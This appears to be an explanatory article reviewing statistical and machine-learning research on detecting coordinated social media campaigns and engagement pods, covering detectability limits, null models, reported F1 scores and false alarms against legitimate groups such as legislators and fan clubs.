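"Reliable" has a fairly generous meaning here. Below this limit, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real group is at least 34 per cent for every possible test. (Tossing a coin would give 100 per cent.)

The paper also analyses two tests that a computer can run quickly. One adds up all the scores in the table, and the other looks for a pattern running through the whole table by computing its largest eigenvalue. At least one of them works if μ is above the smaller of

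√n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1))

For a population of 10,000 accounts, the limits are as follows.

| Group size | No test is reliable below | The fast tests need |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | √(2 × 5.30 ÷ 49) = 0.47 | 100 ÷ 49 = 2.04 |
| 200 | √(2 × 3.91 ÷ 199) = 0.20 | 14,141 ÷ 39,800 = 0.36 |

The fast tests can detect a group of 50 only if the typical pair has a p-value of about 0.05 or lower. For a group of 200, a typical p-value of about 0.26 is low enough, even though a single pair with that value would not look suspicious. Larger groups are easier to find because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of members.

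Between 0.47 and 2.04, a group of 50 may be detectable in principle but not in practice. Checking every possible set of 50 accounts would reveal the group at about 0.66 and above, but there are roughly 3 × 10¹³⁵ such sets. The paper doesn't rule out a better fast test for groups this small.

The formulas also show why narrowing the search helps. If an investigator can reduce the 10,000 accounts to 1,000 that still include all 50 members, the fast tests require a signal of only 0.58. Detecting a chat group of twelve people among 10,000 would require about 9.1, although the formulas are less exact for very small groups. The twelve could reach that level by liking one another's posts within minutes every day, because the evidence from each post adds up, but probably not if they did so only when they remembered.

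Detecting that a group exists is also easier than naming its members, which a platform must do before it can act against them. The limits assume that each pair's score is independent of the others. Real scores are not, because one hyperactive account affects every pair it belongs to, so the figures are better used as a guide than as exact boundaries.

Combining several kinds of action should make coordinated groups easier to detect. If a group gives off an equally strong signal in M independent kinds of action, all the limits fall by a factor of √M, so four kinds would halve them. The improvement was smaller for real campaigns. The data covered seven kinds of action, but the average pair had overlapped in only 1.34 of them, and different members of a campaign tended to do different things. Combining the kinds made a campaign easy to detect only when it was already easy to detect from one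 kind alone.

### Dense clusters almost everywhere

The researchers measured the signal among the labelled accounts for each campaign and kind of action, which gave 199 cases, and compared it with the limits. Under the crudest null model, uniform by action, 84 per cent of the cases should have been easy to detect. Under item virality, only 36 per cent should have been, even though the accounts and posts were the same.

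The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A detector with a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent has an F1 of 0.73. The best new method reached a median F1 of 0.62 on reposts, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. The theory predicted failure well. In the cases it classed as hard or impossible, the new method's median F1 was at most 0.04.

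The comparison with the earlier methods is not quite fair, as the researchers say. They gave their method the number of labelled accounts to look for, whereas the earlier scores came from picking whichever cluster best matched the labels. An investigator on a live platform has neither advantage. She also can't tell beforehand whether her case is easy, because measuring the signal requires knowing who the members are.

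The most troubling result is that a tight, statistically significant cluster of accounts can have little or nothing to do with the campaign. Another of their methods searched each case for the set of accounts with the densest links. Under the uniform-by-account model, this set was significantly denser than chance in 192 of the 199 cases, but it contained more of the campaign's accounts than a random set would in only 143. In at least 49 cases, therefore, the cluster was significant but would not have helped a researcher find the campaign's accounts any better than a random set.

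When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, typically between 4 and 22 per cent of the accounts their best method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. These sets of accounts even had a stronger signal than the operations did. Nobody has established who the other accounts were. They may have been fans, activists, colleagues or an operation that Twitter missed, all of which are labelled as innocent. A dense cluster is a reason to look more closely at the accounts in it, but weak evidence of what they are doing.

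Another odd result is that the crudest null models recovered the campaigns best. The researchers suspect this is because of how the data were collected. Twitter's archive contains everything the suspended accounts posted, while each comparison account contributed at most 100 posts from a campaign's dates. A null model that spreads a suspended account's actions over several years makes any two that fall close together look extraordinary, but the same gap looks ordinary for an account observed for two weeks. A detector can therefore score well partly because the suspended accounts have longer records.

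### Busy accounts and shared interests

The tests so far start with two accounts that acted on the same things and check whether the timing is surprising. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* ignores timing and tests whether the overlap itself is surprising. It keeps the number of times each account acted and the popularity of each post, hashtag or link, but shuffles which accounts used which ones.

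Two pairs of accounts from a Cuban operation each had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier pair. Two accounts that each use ten hashtags would typically reach a similarity of 0.2 by chance, and two that each use 500 would exceed 0.9. A fixed cut-off of, say, 0.7 would therefore flag very active users who are not coordinating.

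The method then multiplies the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, and scores each account by its connections to others. The best version had a mean AUC of about 0.75 over nine operations, but the AUC varied widely. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan operation and 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. These scores also leave out accounts with too little activity to judge. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 labelled accounts were active enough to include.

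A more basic problem with applying the method to real users is that it doesn't account for shared interests, so two vegans who repost the same obscure recipes will look surprisingly similar. Comparing them with other vegans would correct this. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* that this kind of comparison can completely overturn a result.

They were checking a claim by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, that operations run by thirteen different states had deliberately worked together. That study had measured how much the states' accounts interacted, but had no comparison accounts discussing the same subjects. Pantè and colleagues added them, and scored how suspicious each account's interest in another state's operation was:

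(share of the account's reposts that went to the operation) × (its reposts of the operation ÷ the operation's posts)

If someone reposts only 20 posts and ten of them come from an operation with 100 posts, the score is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If someone reposts 1,000 posts and ten of them come from an operation with 10,000 posts, the score is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. Both people reposted ten of an operation's posts, but the second had far more opportunities to do so.

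In 197 tests, no pair of states had accounts that scored significantly higher than the comparison accounts. Operations linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed close to one linked to Qatar, but the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. Qatar was one of the Egyptian and Emirati operations' main targets, so hostility could explain some of the contact. The result doesn't prove that no states cooperated, because some operations had no comparison accounts, and choosing such accounts by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow. But heavy contact between two groups is poor evidence that they agreed to work together until someone has checked how much contact the subject alone produces.

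### Choosing a time window

*Setting the clock* tested time windows from ten seconds to a day for counting two reposts as a match, using 14 operations. With short windows, clusters made up mostly of operation accounts included very few other accounts. Such clusters appeared in more than 80 per cent of windows for the Egyptian and Emirati operation, but hardly ever for an Armenian operation, because its accounts worked more slowly. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but also picked up more ordinary people who had reposted the same things. Overlapping the windows took a lot of computing time and made little difference.

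The researchers calculated the high precision of short windows using only windows in which at least one cluster consisted mostly of operation accounts. Someone without labels can't tell which windows those are, so she would see the good clusters along with all the others and get a lower precision overall.

No single time window would work for all engagement pods. A WhatsApp group whose members must like a new post within the hour should be detectable with a short window. In a typical Telegram pod, where links arrived hours apart, members could follow the rules and almost never act within the same minute.

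The study also found that the clusters whose members most often reposted the same things did not necessarily contain the most operation accounts. A cluster could consist almost entirely of operation accounts that rarely matched more than once in a window, while a tighter one included many ordinary users. This agrees with the finding about dense sets, and it means that investigators who start with the tightest cluster and work down may not reach the clusters with the most operation accounts first.

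### False alarms in Congress and Parliament

Most studies compare campaign accounts with a loose crowd of users who happened to use the same hashtags. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) included groups that are harder to tell apart from campaigns. Their paper, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, compares ten state operations with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, a community of security researchers and a random set of accounts. The security researchers represented people with a common interest, such as fans of a sports team.

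The researchers described each group's activity with 42 numbers, such as how many accounts had posted the same link within a minute of each other, and trained a classifier to separate operations from legitimate groups. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on later activity by groups in its training data. For groups outside the training data, the best F1 was 0.71, with a recall of 88 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. When the researchers made operations rarer, with one for every nine legitimate groups instead of one for every three, precision on the same weekly test fell to 28 per cent.

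The researchers could link only three of the ten days with the most consistent errors to an event. Members of Congress were mistaken for an information operation around the State of the Union address in February 2019 and again when the president declared a national emergency that month. British MPs were mistaken for one on Remembrance Sunday, when they presumably all posted about the same ceremonies. The other seven days were quiet, with a mixture of small signs of coordination, and would be much harder for a platform to anticipate.

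The test was also easier than real detection because the classifier was given complete groups to judge, whereas a platform must first work out which users belong together. Vargas and colleagues concluded that coordination is a matter of degree and that forcing a yes-or-no answer would lead platforms to suspend legitimate users. They recommended the classifier as a source of evidence for human analysts, but thought it needed more work before large-scale use.

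### High scores from newer methods

Several recent methods have much better published scores, and the same questions apply to them: where the labels came from, how common coordinated accounts were in the data, and whether the test included groups that were not used to develop the method.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each account's history into a string of symbols for posts, reposts, replies and pauses. They divided these strings into sessions and measured how much each session differed from the next. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. The method reached a mean F1 of 0.88 over 32 campaigns, compared with 0.53 to 0.76 for three older methods.

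In that test, half the accounts belonged to an operation. If only 1 per cent did, and the method misclassified both groups at the same rate, about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. The researchers also tested each account against labelled accounts from its own campaign, so the result is more comparable to the 0.98 that Vargas and colleagues got for known operations than to their 0.71 for new ones. The ranking of methods also depended on the data. On a network of AI-run cryptocurrency bots, a simple check for accounts that had reposted the same things scored 0.99, while the new method scored 0.94.

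Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, identified Russian trolls on Reddit by what they did next in a given situation, such as starting a thread, commenting or waiting for a reply. The median macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for trolls and ordinary users, was 94.9 per cent, and 91.4 per cent after only three actions. Ordinary users are easy to classify correctly when they are the great majority, so the average could combine nearly 100 per cent for them with about 90 per cent for trolls.

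All 99 troll accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, and Reddit had identified them. They were busiest in the American early morning, started many threads and seldom replied to anyone. This is the pattern of employees in Russia carrying out an assignment, and the method may be excellent at recognising it. A pod member who writes forty friendly comments in her lunch break behaves quite differently, and so would a troll farm with different instructions. Even within this group, 18 accounts behaved much more like ordinary users.

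Ding, Han and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, reported an F1 of 87.3 per cent. Their system tests whether one account's past activity helps to predict another's, and treats this as evidence that one influences the other. But the activity of two fans who both react whenever a singer posts might also be mutually predictive, and quite strongly so. The data again included the Russian operation, along with Reddit records and collections of bots. None of these three studies tested its method on a group of real users who had agreed to act together, so their scores are little guide to how well the methods would detect such a group.

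### Telling a pod from a fan club

Suppose a platform finds sixty genuine accounts that keep liking the same posts within minutes. They might be a pod or a singer's fan club, and four kinds of evidence could help the platform tell which.

Reciprocity seems the most promising, and the suspicion score that Pantè and colleagues used for states could measure it between individuals. If Maya gives 20 of her 200 monthly likes to Jo, who posted 25 times, she scores 20/200 × 20/25, or 0.08. A fan who gives 20 of her 200 likes to a singer with 25 posts gets the same score, so the platform has to calculate the score in both directions to see whether the likes are returned.

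Even then, members of a large pod might score low, because a Telegram queue doesn't match them in pairs. The platform would have to check whether members give about as much engagement as they receive across the whole group over several weeks. This might well work, but no published study has tested it on a pod.

Another sign of coordination is that users engage with posts on topics that don't otherwise interest them, whereas fans of a singer presumably like her music. This helps detect pods that accept any topic, but not pods restricted to one. It can also wrongly flag old school friends, who may like each other's photographs of fishing, knitting and babies without caring about those subjects.

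A change in behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination if it is sudden and several people share it. Someone who has liked five posts a day for years and then starts commenting on forty strangers' posts every morning may have joined a pod, or may have lost their job and decided to become an influencer. Ariyarathne and colleagues point out that genuine users also change over time. Their method covers posting but not likes, which most pods trade.

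A platform could combine these clues, but their combined weight depends on whether innocent groups show them independently of one another. Suppose 1 per cent of groups like this one are pods and each clue is ten times as common among pods as among other groups. If the clues are independent, one raises the chance that the sixty accounts are a pod to 9 per cent, two raise it to 50 per cent and three to 91 per cent. But a dozen mothers who meet at an antenatal class will start liking each other's posts in the same month, return nearly every like and have little else in common, so they would show all three clues at once.

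The remaining evidence is the agreement itself. Somebody has to read it to tell the two groups apart, because a fan club may also agree on a day and an hour. Members who ask each other to play a new single on Friday are campaigning for something they like, whereas members who must comment on five other links before submitting their own are trading engagement, whatever they think of the posts. An investigator who has both the rule and the record of likes can check who followed the rule instead of guessing from the shape of a cluster.
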